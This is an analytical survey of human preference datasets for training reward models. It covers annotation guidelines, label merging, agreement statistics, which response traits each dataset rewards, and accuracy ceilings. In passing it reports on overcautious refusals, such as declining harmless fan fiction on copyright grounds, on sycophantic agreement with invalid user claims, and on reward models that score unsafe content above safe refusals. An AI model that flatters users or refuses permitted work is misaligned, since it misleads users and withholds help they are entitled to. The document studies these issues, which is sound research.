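| Dataset | Criterion | Priority rule | Scale | Ties | Merging of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, helpfulness | More helpful and honest | Annotator's judgement | Graded choice between two | Weakest preferences dropped | One annotator per choice |
| Anthropic, red-teaming | More harmful, reversed for training | Annotator's judgement | Graded choice between two | Weakest preferences dropped | One annotator per choice |
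| InstructGPT, training | Helpful, truthful, harmless | Helpfulness first | Ranking of 4 to 9 responses | Allowed, then dropped | Each ranking split into 6 to 36 pairs |
| InstructGPT, final evaluation | Helpful, truthful, harmless | Truthfulness and harmlessness first, with an exception | Rating from 1 to 7, then ranking | Encouraged | Win rate against a baseline model |
| HelpSteer2 | Five qualities, plus safety | None | 0 to 4 for each quality | Equal ratings possible | Mean without outliers |
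| HelpSteer2-Preference | Instructions, correctness, formatting, clarity | In that order, then the shorter response | Six options, or "neither valid" | No tie option | Mean of the three closest labels |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Overall helpfulness, correctness | In that order | Six options, or "neither valid" | No tie option | Mean of the three closest labels |
| UltraFeedback | Four attributes | None | Score for each attribute | Equal averages possible | Mean of the four scores |
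| LMArena | Voter's own | None | A or B | "Tie" or "both bad" | One vote per comparison |
| Stanford Human Preferences | Voters' own | None | Reddit score | No pair formed | Sum of votes |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, human-checked part | Written for each pair | Varies by pair | Winner and loser | Undecidable pairs discarded | Annotator's final judgement |

### One medical question under six rules

Suppose a user feels well again, wants to stop taking an antidepressant, and asks a chatbot for a schedule for coming off it. The chatbot could respond in three ways:

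- The full answer sets out a four-week schedule of dose cuts. The schedule is reasonable for many patients, but the answer wrongly adds that it suits everyone.
- The hedged answer warns against stopping suddenly and explains that doctors usually lower the dose in steps. It advises the user to get the schedule from their doctor.
- The refusal consists of a statement that the chatbot can't give medical advice and a suggestion to see a doctor.

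The table shows the order in which each guideline would probably place the three responses and the clause that decides it. The last column gives the accuracy, across the three possible pairs of responses, of a hypothetical reward model that has learned InstructGPT's training rule perfectly and so ranks the full answer first and the refusal last.

| Guideline | Likely order, best first | Deciding clause | Accuracy |
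|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, training | Full, hedged, refusal | Helpfulness comes before truthfulness and harmlessness | 3 of 3 |
| InstructGPT, final evaluation | Hedged, refusal, full | The exception for much more helpful responses excludes medical advice | 1 of 3 |
| Anthropic, helpfulness | Hedged, full, refusal | On sensitive questions, the chatbot should be humble and recommend an expert | 2 of 3 |
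| Anthropic, red-teaming | Refusal, hedged, full | Errors in vital information count as harmful | 0 of 3 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Full, hedged, refusal | Following instructions comes before correctness | 3 of 3 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | No label | Annotators skip requests for medical advice | No score |

The model's scores range from 0% to 100% although its ranking never changes.

These rankings are predictions from the written rules, and some are more certain than others. InstructGPT's evaluation rule is clear on this case. If the user had asked for a running schedule instead, the stakes would be low, and the full answer would rank higher under the same rule as long as its error was slight.

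HelpSteer2-Preference leaves more room for disagreement. Its annotators were also told to prefer a response that expresses uncertainty when a question has no definite answer, which favours the hedged answer. But this advice comes under correctness, which ranks below following instructions. An annotator who thought the false claim ruined the schedule might still choose the hedged answer.

An annotator in Anthropic's red-teaming task might find the hedged answer and the refusal almost equally harmless. Anthropic dropped comparisons with only the weakest preference, so this pair might never enter the dataset. The model would then score 0 of 2.

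HelpSteer3-Preference differs from the others because its instruction to skip medical advice changes which prompts are in the dataset, which is a source of covariate shift. A reward model trained on the dataset sees few examples of how to weigh caution against completeness in medicine, so on a medical test it would have to rely on what it learned from other subjects.

For many medical pairs, the guidelines would not produce conflicting labels. One example in *HelpSteer2* is a request for ways to prevent and treat eczema. One response is a long list of treatments that breaks off mid-word, and the other attributes the disease to a tainted soul. Any of these rules that produced a label would favour the list. The antidepressant example was built to produce conflict, so how often real pairs do so would have to be measured.

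### Scales and merging rules

Whether annotators rate responses separately or compare them directly can change which one counts as better, even when the criteria stay much the same. Nvidia's annotators did both for the same pairs, first rating each response and then comparing the two. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found that the ratings and preferences usually matched, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in helpfulness ratings and the strength of the preference. But annotators still preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, which a dataset built from the ratings would treat as ties.

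The researchers take this as a sign that direct comparison picks up finer differences than a five-point scale. That is plausible, but the comparison also had no tie option, because the researchers wanted annotators to commit to a choice. Some annotators wrote in their explanations that the two responses were equal, but their choices were still recorded as preferences.

The rule for merging labels can add to this effect. Three to five people compared each pair, and Nvidia kept the three labels closest to each other, averaged them and rounded the result. Suppose the annotators have no preference and each tosses a coin to decide which response to call slightly better. The merged label then favours one response only if at least three labels match, because otherwise the average rounds to zero. At least three labels match 25% of the time with three annotators, 62.5% with four and 100% with five.

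Nvidia's published agreement figures are hard to interpret because its filtering selects labels for their agreement. The weighted kappa for the raw comparisons was 0.489. It rose to 0.843 after Nvidia kept the three closest labels for each pair and removed the pairs on which even those labels were far apart, and to 0.878 after it also removed pairs whose labels averaged zero. Part of this increase follows automatically from the filtering, though Wang, Bukharin and colleagues regard it as evidence that removing outliers improves agreement.

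Nvidia's filtering also removes some of the most disputed pairs. Suppose four annotators give −3, −1, 2 and 3 on a scale from "response 1 much better" to "response 2 much better". Nvidia first drops the −3. The remaining labels still span four points, so it discards the pair. A reward model tested on such data is therefore not tested on many of the pairs that annotators disagreed about most.

Different groups of annotators can also use the same scale differently. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators from the vendor Scale AI labelled the general, science and code questions, and most of their merged labels are near "better" for one response or the other. Annotators from another vendor, Translated, labelled the questions in other languages, and their labels cluster around zero. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to judge more firmly, and that the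 prompts in other languages may have been easier, with smaller differences between the responses. The data aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

### The same posts under three instructions

To isolate the effect of the instructions, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned people different instructions for labelling the same texts in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They studied hate speech rather than AI responses.

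Annotation can be descriptive or prescriptive, depending on the dataset's aim. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own views, as in an opinion survey. A researcher who studies how opinions about hate speech differ needs labels of this kind. In prescriptive annotation, all annotators apply one view set out in the guideline, which is what a social media company needs if it wants to enforce its content policy.

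For the experiment, 60 people labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful, in three groups of 20.

| Group | Question | Further instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Control | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Prescriptive | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guideline | 93.7% | 0.78 |

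The detailed guideline raised raw agreement by about 20 percentage points over both other groups, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance. Asking about "criteria" and adding a short definition made no clear difference. The control group disagreed about much the same posts as the descriptive group, which suggests that its members relied on their own views.

The less common of the two labels, as estimated from each group's kappa, made up about 20% of all labels in the descriptive and control groups and about 17% in the prescriptive group. If it was the same label in each group, the guideline hardly changed how often that label was used and mainly led annotators to agree more on individual posts.

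The experiment does not show how many posts would get a different majority label, the closest equivalent to a preference pair changing its winner. Hate speech may also be easier to define than a good answer to an open question. The control group's results are still a reason for caution about preference data, because Anthropic's crowdworkers had a one-line criterion and some advice, which is closer to the control group's instructions than to a detailed guideline. Röttger and colleagues consider this kind of middle course the worst option, because the resulting labels neither properly capture the range of annotators' opinions nor consistently follow one rule.

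Liu and colleagues relabelled preference pairs under the same criterion but changed who did the labelling and what help they had. They took pairs that people had labelled using search engines and language models, and checked how often four other procedures gave the same label.

| Procedure | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
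| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

The procedures most like the one that produced the original labels had an advantage, so the ranking is not a neutral measure of quality. The gap between the columns is more informative. Every procedure scored 5 to 12 points lower on subjective pairs, even though annotators had discarded the pairs they could not decide on.

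### Are stricter guidelines the cure?

Röttger and colleagues' result is the best argument for strict guidelines. When all annotators are supposed to apply the same rule, a disagreement means that someone misapplied it or that the rule has a gap, and the project's organizers can correct either. A written rule also lets outsiders see which view a dataset represents and object to it.

Annotators can still disagree even when they find a guideline clear. In a survey of InstructGPT's annotators, all 19 respondents said the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do. Yet OpenAI's training annotators agreed on only about 73% of comparisons. The respondents may have understood the criteria but weighed them differently, which OpenAI allowed by telling them to use their best judgement on difficult trade-offs.

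Annotators who agree on a label also may not have followed the same rule, or any written rule. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues, 2024) tested this on sentences to be classified as subjective or objective using 12 written criteria. One pair of annotators assigned the labels directly. Another pair only named the criteria that applied to each sentence, and the researchers derived the labels from these. Both pairs were given the same two batches of 100 sentences.

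The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. The annotators who named criteria reached 0.46 and 0.58 on the derived labels in the two batches, but only 0.29 and 0.39 on the criteria. When they chose different criteria, the label was usually still the same. The pair who assigned labels directly reached 0.54 and 0.62, but reported relying increasingly on their own standards and consulting the guideline mainly for difficult sentences.

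These numbers are rough because only two people used each method, and 12 criteria offer more ways to disagree than two labels. But the study shows how a dataset can have fairly high agreement on labels while its annotators apply different rules. Recording the criterion behind each label would reveal these differences, but naming criteria took about 150 minutes per batch, compared with 60 for assigning labels.

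Even if annotators follow it perfectly, a strict guideline can make labels more consistent but a worse measure of what users want. Suppose 60% of users would prefer the hedged answer about antidepressants and 40% the full one. Under a guideline that puts instructions first, 95% of annotators might label the full answer as better. A reward model that prefers the full answer would then agree with 95% of the annotators but only 40% of the users.

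Whether that matters depends on the purpose of the test. A company that has decided how its chatbot should handle medical questions can reasonably measure whether a reward model follows that decision, even if most users would prefer something else. If the aim is to predict users' choices, the test needs descriptive labels, but a representative picture of opinion can take dozens or even hundreds of people per item. In one study that Röttger and colleagues cite, 641 people labelled 15 posts. Researchers also cannot easily tell a sincere minority view from a mistake, because they have no rule to check the labels against.

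Strict guidelines can also cause problems when developers combine datasets labelled under different guidelines. In early experiments, Liu and colleagues found that reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to learn superficial features such as text format. Stating the intended preference for each pair helped the researchers avoid such conflicts and improved the labels that language models produced. They left these results out of their main paper because they had not studied them enough.

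## Do public preference datasets reward opposite things?

Public preference datasets reward opposite things for some kinds of response pairs, most clearly when one response refuses a request and the other complies. LMArena voters usually chose the response that complied, while the labels in Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset favour refusing violent or illegal requests. For more common qualities, such as directness and formatting, the datasets mostly reward the same things, though to different degrees.

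The most detailed evidence comes from Movva and colleagues, who analysed seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions. Earlier researchers had chosen a few qualities in advance, such as length or politeness, and tested whether annotators liked them. Movva and colleagues instead identified the qualities from the data, so their method can detect preferences that nobody thought to test for.

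### From response pairs to readable features

The method has four steps:

1. An embedding model converts each response into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its content. The researchers subtract one response's list from the other's, which leaves a representation of how the two differ.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to rebuild these differences from a few reusable components called features. Each dataset gets its own 32 features, of which about four are active in a typical pair. A feature's sign shows which response has more of the quality.
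3. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes the difference in words, for example "refuses user's request". A second language model applies this description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if these judgements correlate with its values, and on average about 20 of the 32 pass.
4. For each remaining feature, a regression estimates how well it predicts the label.

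The regression is

$$\Pr(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell),$$

where $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$, $\ell$ is the difference in word count and $\beta_j$ shows how strongly the feature predicts the choice. The length term matters because refusals are usually short. Without it, a general liking for long responses could look like a dislike of refusals.

Movva and colleagues convert the result into a change in win rate, which compares pairs where response A has more of the feature with pairs where response B does. Because they randomized the order of the responses, a change of −31 points for refusals means that, with length held constant, the refusing response won about 35% of the time and the other response about 65%.

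The first three steps don't use the labels, so they show only what a dataset can measure. The regression shows which preferences the dataset's annotators expressed.

### How much of the signal the features recover

To measure how much the features miss, the researchers also trained a conventional reward model on each dataset, starting from the language model Llama-3.2-3B. They compared the two by AUC, which is the chance that a predictor gives A a higher probability of winning in a randomly chosen pair that A won than in a randomly chosen pair that A lost. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

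| Dataset | AUC, sparse features | AUC, reward model | Share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit (Stanford Human Preferences) | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| Anthropic helpful-harmless | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |

The average share is 67%, which is high for a predictor that uses about four features per pair. But the features explain LMArena's labels almost completely and miss most of what a reward model learns from Anthropic's labels. One reason may be that the features describe only the responses, while whether a refusal is appropriate depends on the request. In Anthropic's data, an embedding-based predictor improved from 0.647 to 0.674 when the researchers let the effect of a response depend on the prompt.

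Some Community Alignment annotators explained why they chose a response, and these explanations offer another check because the method never used them. In 5,000 pairs, 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33% for four inactive features picked at random. Three outside researchers also rated 47 predictive features and found all of them interpretable and 41 helpful for understanding what people prefer. The features are therefore probably real patterns in the data, though the list is incomplete.

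### One instruction, two sets of measurable preferences

Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values, but the two datasets' features have little in common. PRISM's features mostly concern tone and whether the model engages. For example, when a user asks about abortion, one response may give substantive information while the other declines to discuss it. Community Alignment's features concern content, such as whether a response recommends luxury or budget options, or mentions the environment.

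The likely reason is how each project produced its responses. PRISM sampled them from 21 language models, which vary in style and in how readily they refuse requests. Community Alignment took all four candidates from one model, prompted to express diverse values. According to *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), the labels also differ, because PRISM's users scored every response from 1 to 100, while Community Alignment's users only picked the best of four.

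The responses that annotators are given to compare can also make their preferences misleading. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowers a response's win rate by 34 points, although three-quarters of the annotators describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The examples suggest that they objected to responses that raised sustainability where it was irrelevant. One user asked for outfit ideas for a formal event, and the losing response recommended renting or buying second-hand to protect the environment. A reward model trained on such pairs could learn to penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it.

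### Where the labels conflict and where they agree

The table shows some of the strongest or most telling features that Movva and colleagues found. PKU-SafeRLHF is a dataset built for safety training.

| Dataset | What the response does | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Anthropic helpful-harmless | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
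| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 | 27% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |
| PRISM | Keeps a neutral, formal tone | +9 | 10% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Answers with concrete, practical suggestions | +36 | 24% |
| Anthropic helpful-harmless | Gives direct advice instead of asking for clarification | +7 | 24% |

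The datasets conflict most clearly on refusals. Movva and colleagues checked the LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and found that they typically paired a justified refusal with unsafe content, which voters overwhelmingly chose. Avoiding sexual content also lowered the win rate by 14 points, and this effect remained after the researchers removed every pair that contained an explicit refusal, so dislike of being refused doesn't fully explain the votes.

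The datasets agree more on direct, relevant answers and structured formatting, which both tend to win, though not all annotators prefer them. Formatting was the most divisive feature in Community Alignment. Lists won easily overall, but an estimated 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs.

The first three rows of the table don't compare exactly the same thing, because each dataset has its own features. Movva and colleagues therefore also wrote one list of features to test across datasets. In 10,000 random pairs per dataset, a language model judged which response showed each feature more. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena and lowered it in Anthropic's data. LMArena voters strongly favoured an informal tone, while in PRISM it had the largest negative effect of any feature on the list. A critical stance that emphasises harms was favoured on Reddit and disfavoured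 in Community Alignment.

That list did not include plain refusals, but *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tested them separately. The researchers had a language model judge which response in a pair showed more of each of 40 traits, then compared its judgments with people's choices. They calculated kappa with chance agreement set at 50%, so $(1+\kappa)/2$ is the share of pairs in which people preferred the response with more of the trait. The table shows these shares, excluding pairs where either the people or the language model did not choose between the responses.

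| Response with more of this trait | Wins in MultiPref | Wins in LMArena | Wins in PRISM | Share of pairs where the trait applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to answer | 59% | 13% | 34% | 5–16% |
| Contains less harmful information | 67% | 34% | 69% | 6–12% |
| Uses casual language | 60% | 60% | 35% | 7–17% |
| Uses humour | 73% | 69% | 42% | 1–5% |
| Has more structured formatting | 75% | 62% | 73% | 20–71% |
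| Is more verbose | 68% | 58% | 64% | 94–96% |
| Is more factually correct | 76% | 68% | 76% | 14–30% |

This is good independent evidence of a real conflict over refusals and harmful content. It also separates the two, because PRISM's users disliked refusals but preferred less harmful responses. Many of the refusals they saw were to discuss a controversial subject, which may explain the difference.

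Refusals in LMArena win much less often here than in Movva and colleagues' analysis, where they won about 35% of the time. The sparse feature was active in 16% of LMArena pairs, but a language model found an explicit refusal in only about 9%. The feature probably also picks up milder forms of evasion, which would weaken the measured effect.

The largest reversals between datasets occur on the rarest traits. The more offensive response won about 87% of the time in LMArena and 15% in MultiPref, but the two responses differed in offensiveness in only 70 of 10,000 LMArena comparisons. Preferences on common traits, such as verbosity and formatting, run in the same direction in all three datasets. Two datasets can therefore agree on most of their pairs and still conflict sharply on safety.

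In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found a weaker conflict over sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who should be corrected. A language model graded how strongly each response agreed with the user's claims. Leaving out ties, the more agreeable response won about 59% of comparisons in both LMArena and Anthropic's data and 52% in Community Alignment.

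The difference was larger when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. LMArena's voters preferred the more agreeable response 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, the figure was −2.3 points. The sign is different, but −2.3 is close to zero, so LMArena's voters rewarded agreement with invalid claims, while Community Alignment's annotators were roughly indifferent to it. The researchers suggest that LMArena's voters may pick the response they personally like, while Community Alignment's annotators may be thinking more about values.

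### What happens after 1,000 labels are flipped

A conflict between labels matters most if reward models learn it. Movva and colleagues tested whether they do by training a reward model from Llama-3.2-3B on LMArena votes and measuring its accuracy on RewardBench 2, a benchmark by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025). The model scored 8.9% on the safety part, where guessing would give 25% because each of the 450 prompts has one correct response and three wrong ones.

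The researchers then found the LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, swapped the winner and loser, and retrained the model. After 1,000 swaps, the model's safety accuracy was 46.2%. Its accuracy on the rest of the benchmark, including mathematics and instruction following, did not clearly change.

The first score is so far below chance that the model must have detected something that separates the correct responses from the others and scored it in the wrong direction. Random guessing would get about 112 of the 450 prompts right, and rarely fewer than 94, but this model got only about 40. Randomly wrong labels in the benchmark could not explain this, since they would pull the score towards 25%.

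If the three wrong responses are equally strong and each response's chance of coming first is its share of the total strength, as in Bradley and Terry's model, 8.9% corresponds to an accuracy of about 23% on pairs of one right and one wrong response, and 46.2% corresponds to about 72%. The swaps therefore moved the reward model from usually scoring the wrong response higher to usually scoring the right one higher.

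A weak model is unlikely to explain the score, because Malik and colleagues report 93.1% on the same safety prompts for a reward model that Liu and colleagues trained from Llama-3.2-3B on other data. Benchmark errors can't explain it either, unless there are far more of them than anyone has found. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged only six safety items, including one where the response marked correct refuses to write a *Game of Thrones* script on copyright grounds and the rejected response is harmless fan fiction.

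A model that scores below chance might have learned that unsafe content is good, that refusals are bad, or that long responses beat short ones. Any of these would lower its score on a test where the right answer is usually a refusal, so the score alone can't identify which one it learned. The swaps show that the labels on refusals were a large part of the cause, but not that the retrained model assesses danger accurately. Malik and colleagues set one noncompliant response against three compliant ones for each safety prompt, so a model that preferred every refusal to every compliant response would do very well. A fuller test would include harmless requests that a model ought to answer.

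### New ratings for chat models

LMArena also uses its votes to rate chat models with Elo scores, which rise when a model wins and fall when it loses. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the scores with the 1,000 labels reversed, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro after gaining 112 points, enough to turn an even match into one it would win about 66% of the time. Llama 4 Maverick fell five places.

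The new ratings are better for rewarding justified refusals but worse as a record of what voters wanted, because 1,000 of the votes have been reversed. Some reversals are harder to defend than others. One of the strongest examples is a request for a comic interview with a plane-crash survivor who seems to have eaten her companions. One model wrote it and another refused because of the "implied harmful acts". Some readers would call that refusal excessive, and a policy for fiction could reasonably favour either response.

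### Guidelines, people and prompts change together

These studies show that labels conflict between datasets, but they can't show how much of the conflict comes from the guidelines, because the annotators and the reasons for their requests also differed. An LMArena voter who asks for an explicit story presumably wants one, whereas Anthropic's red-teaming workers were trying to make the chatbot misbehave.

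The features are also only correlated with annotators' choices. A feature may predict a choice because annotators cared about it or because it often accompanies something else they cared about. Movva and colleagues point out that a reward model can learn the association in either case, so the distinction matters less for predicting what a model will learn than for explaining why people chose as they did.

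The sign can change even when people follow the same rules. Suppose everyone likes jokes in reply to playful questions and dislikes them in reply to serious ones. A dataset with mostly playful questions would show a preference for jokes, and one with mostly serious questions would show the opposite. This would be covariate shift, not concept shift. The features describe only the responses, so they can't rule it out. The RewardBench 2 result is stronger evidence for opposed rules on refusals, because the test used the same prompts before and after the labels were flipped.

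MultiPref can be used to test, in part, how much the annotators matter, because experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo all judged the same 10,000 pairs. Findeis and colleagues found that all of them favoured the same main traits. On a scale from −1 to 1, the preference for verbosity was 0.30 to 0.32 among experts, 0.37 among non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. Across the three datasets, the same preference ranged from 0.16 to 0.34. At least for this trait, changing the annotators made less difference than changing the whole dataset, although MultiPref's hired annotators may be more alike than LMArena's voters and Anthropic's crowdworkers.

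None of these figures gives a conflict share, the fraction of pairs whose winner differs between two guidelines. Only relabelling the same pairs would.

### Do people share a small set of preferences?

*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) reports that 21 categories of preference capture more than 89% of the variation between people. If so, datasets might differ much less than the conflicts above suggest.

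They gave GPT-4o 18,319 LMArena comparisons, each with the user's choice, and had it generate possible reasons for that choice. After basic clean-up, this left 4,469 distinct preferences. GPT-4o grouped these into 230 categories, and the researchers kept the 21 that appeared in at least 1% of the comparisons. Those 21 cover more than 89% of the 4,469 preferences.

Fifty people then saw some of the pairs, were told which response had won, and chose the likely reasons from a list. They picked GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time and "other reason(s)" about 8% of the time. This is decent evidence that a short list of categories can describe most choices in a way people find plausible. But the raters were explaining someone else's choice, and the voters may have had different reasons.

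The 89% also measures something narrower than agreement about which response is better. The 21 categories include both thoroughness, which appears in 39% of the comparisons, and conciseness, which appears in 15%. Two people's reasons can fit the list perfectly even if they choose opposite responses to the rice question, one for its detail and the other for its brevity. The weights also vary by subject. Humour hardly matters in conversations about computing but is an unusually common reason in those about the arts and humanities.

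The finding is therefore compatible with Movva and colleagues' results. People may judge responses by much the same qualities but disagree about whether a quality makes a response better or worse, and by how much. Vodrahalli and colleagues used only LMArena, so their study can't show whether other datasets reward the same qualities. They also asked GPT-4o to give "stylistic" reasons, so the study is a poor test of the sharpest conflict, which is over whether a model should answer a harmful request at all.

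## How high can accuracy go when annotators disagree?

When annotators disagree, every reward model's expected accuracy is below 100%, because the model has no information about whose opinion each label records. The highest expected accuracy can be up to 12.5 percentage points above the rate at which annotators agree with each other, although researchers have often assumed that the two are equal.

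### The claim about older test sets

In *RewardBench*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) wrote that Anthropic's helpful-harmless data and OpenAI's summaries are "known to have ceilings on accuracy between 60 and 70%" because annotators disagree. They cite *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* by Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), but that paper reports agreement of about 60% to 70%, not a ceiling on accuracy. Its examples are Anthropic's data (63%) and InstructGPT (72.6%), whose annotators did not label OpenAI's summaries.

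The assumption that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance is older than RLHF. It was the main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016).

RewardBench includes four older test sets for consistency with earlier work: 9,000 pairs of summaries, 6,192 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness task, 1,741 pairs of Reddit comments and 221 pairs from an earlier Anthropic collection. The four sets count equally within their section, so each of the 221 pairs has about 41 times the weight of a pair of summaries. Lambert and colleagues first gave this section the same weight as each of the other four sections, but later halved it because of "noise, lack of clearly defined tasks, etc.", which cut its share of the final score from 20% to 11%. The top model in the revised ranking scored 74.3% on the older sets and 77% to 97% on the other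 sections. The change in weight alone raises its overall score from 87.5% to 89.0%.

Several other reward models also averaged around 75% on the older sets. That doesn't disprove a 70% ceiling on the two sets named in the claim, because the Reddit pairs and the 221 Anthropic pairs may be easier. Lambert and colleagues had filtered the Reddit pairs to widen the gap in votes. Yeh and colleagues' model is better evidence against the ceiling, since it reached 72% on Anthropic's original test labels.

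### From agreement to a ceiling

Suppose each label in a test set comes from one annotator picked at random. For pair $i$, let $m_i$ be the share of all possible annotators who prefer the more popular response, so $m_i$ lies between 0.5 and 1. A reward model does best by scoring the popular response higher, and it then matches the label with probability $m_i$. The accuracy ceiling is the average over all $N$ pairs:

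$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i.$$

In *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) express the same quantity as a minimum error rate, $1-C$.

Two annotators picked at random agree when both choose the popular response or both choose the other one. Their expected raw agreement is therefore

$$q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[m_i^2+(1-m_i)^2\right].$$

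On any single pair, the ceiling exceeds agreement by

$$m_i-\left[m_i^2+(1-m_i)^2\right]=(1-m_i)(2m_i-1),$$

which is never negative, so $C$ is at least $q$. The model has an advantage because it can side with the majority every time, while a human annotator is sometimes in the minority.

To find the upper limit, rewrite agreement as

$$2q-1=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(2m_i-1)^2.$$

An average of squares is at least as large as the square of the average, so $2q-1 \ge (2C-1)^2$. Together, the two results give

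$$q \;\le\; C \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2q-1}}{2}.$$

The accuracy ceiling equals the agreement rate when, on each pair, annotators either all agree or split evenly. It reaches the upper limit when they split in the same proportion on every pair.

| Agreement between two annotators | Lowest possible ceiling | Share of unanimous pairs in that case | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 63% | 26% | 75.5% |
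| 73% | 73% | 46% | 84% |
| 81% | 81% | 62% | 89% |
| 90% | 90% | 80% | 95% |

So a reward model that scores 80% where annotators agree 73% of the time may just be good at predicting the majority's choice, rather than superhuman. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, treats a score clearly above the ceiling as a sign that something is wrong. The likely causes are an underestimated ceiling, test labels that leaked into training, or a ceiling calculated for a different kind of label.

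$C$ is also an expected value, so a model can exceed it by luck on a small test set. With a ceiling of 75% and 221 pairs, a model that always picks the popular response could plausibly score between 69% and 81%.

### When the formula does not apply

The two annotators must come from the same population as the person who supplied the test label. Anthropic's 63% doesn't meet this condition because it compares researchers with crowdworkers. A researcher's choice can be treated as a prediction of a crowdworker's label, so the ceiling on accuracy against crowdworkers' labels is at least 63%. The ceiling would be 100% if the crowdworkers all agreed with each other and the researchers differed from them on 37% of pairs.

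The formula also assumes that the model has no information about who supplied the label. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) describes a case where this assumption fails. Earlier studies found that experts agree on 82% to 88% of brain recordings when classifying them as normal or abnormal. Models beat that range on one dataset because a single team had labelled all of it, and a model can learn one team's judgement. Something similar may happen to a lesser degree in Anthropic's data, where the crowdworkers who chose between responses also wrote the requests, since the wording of a request might reveal something about the writer's preferences.

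Counting ties as disagreements can make the estimated ceiling too low. In Yan and colleagues' data, the two groups had 70% agreement but chose opposite winners on only 4.5% of the pairs. The other disagreements all involved a tie. Putting 70% into the formula would give a ceiling of 70% to 82%, which is far too low for a test that contains only the pairs on which both groups named a winner.

Averaging the observed majority shares instead of using the formula makes the ceiling look too high when each pair has few annotators. Suppose opinion on a pair is evenly divided and three annotators label it. They all agree a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise, so the average observed majority share is 75%, although the true share is 50%. Ushio and colleagues prove that this bias is never downward. As labels are added, the bias shrinks quickly on clear-cut pairs and slowly on evenly divided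 ones.

Inoshita estimated the accuracy ceiling for GoEmotions, a collection of texts with about 3.4 annotators each. With seven categories of emotion, the estimate ranged from 61% to 74% depending on how it was corrected for the small number of labels. Raw agreement isn't biased by having few labels, and two independent labels per pair are enough to estimate it, but it gives a range for the ceiling instead of a single number.

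### Merged labels

A test set can also use the majority choice of several annotators as its label. If 84% of annotators favour the popular response on every pair, a model that always picks it matches a single random label 84% of the time. It matches the majority of three random annotators with probability

$$m^3+3m^2(1-m)=0.84^3+3(0.84^2)(0.16)\approx 0.93.$$

With five annotators, the ceiling rises to 97%. A single human annotator outside the panel would match the three-person majority only about 79% of the time, so a reward model with 88% accuracy would do clearly better than an individual annotator but still make avoidable mistakes.

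Merging labels doesn't always help this much. Annotators who split 84–16 on every pair agree with each other 73% of the time, but so do annotators who are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. In the second case, a three-person majority on a split pair is still equally likely to favor either response, so the accuracy ceiling stays at 73%. A benchmark's developers therefore can't tell from the agreement rate alone whether extra labels would make the test more predictable.

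### Leaving out disputed pairs

Developers can drop the pairs on which annotators disagree instead of merging their labels. Suppose that, out of 100 pairs, everyone agrees on 46 and opinion is evenly divided on the other 54. Three people label each pair, and the developers keep only the pairs on which all three labels match. They keep all 46 clear pairs and about 13.5 of the divided ones, on which the three annotators happened to make the same choice.

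A reward model that gets every clear pair right and has an even chance on the others would score 73% before the filtering and about 89% afterwards, although the model had not changed. The developers could truthfully report that their annotators agreed on every remaining pair, but the ceiling would still be 89%, because chance decided the labels on the remaining pairs on which people differ. The test would also have lost three-quarters of such pairs.

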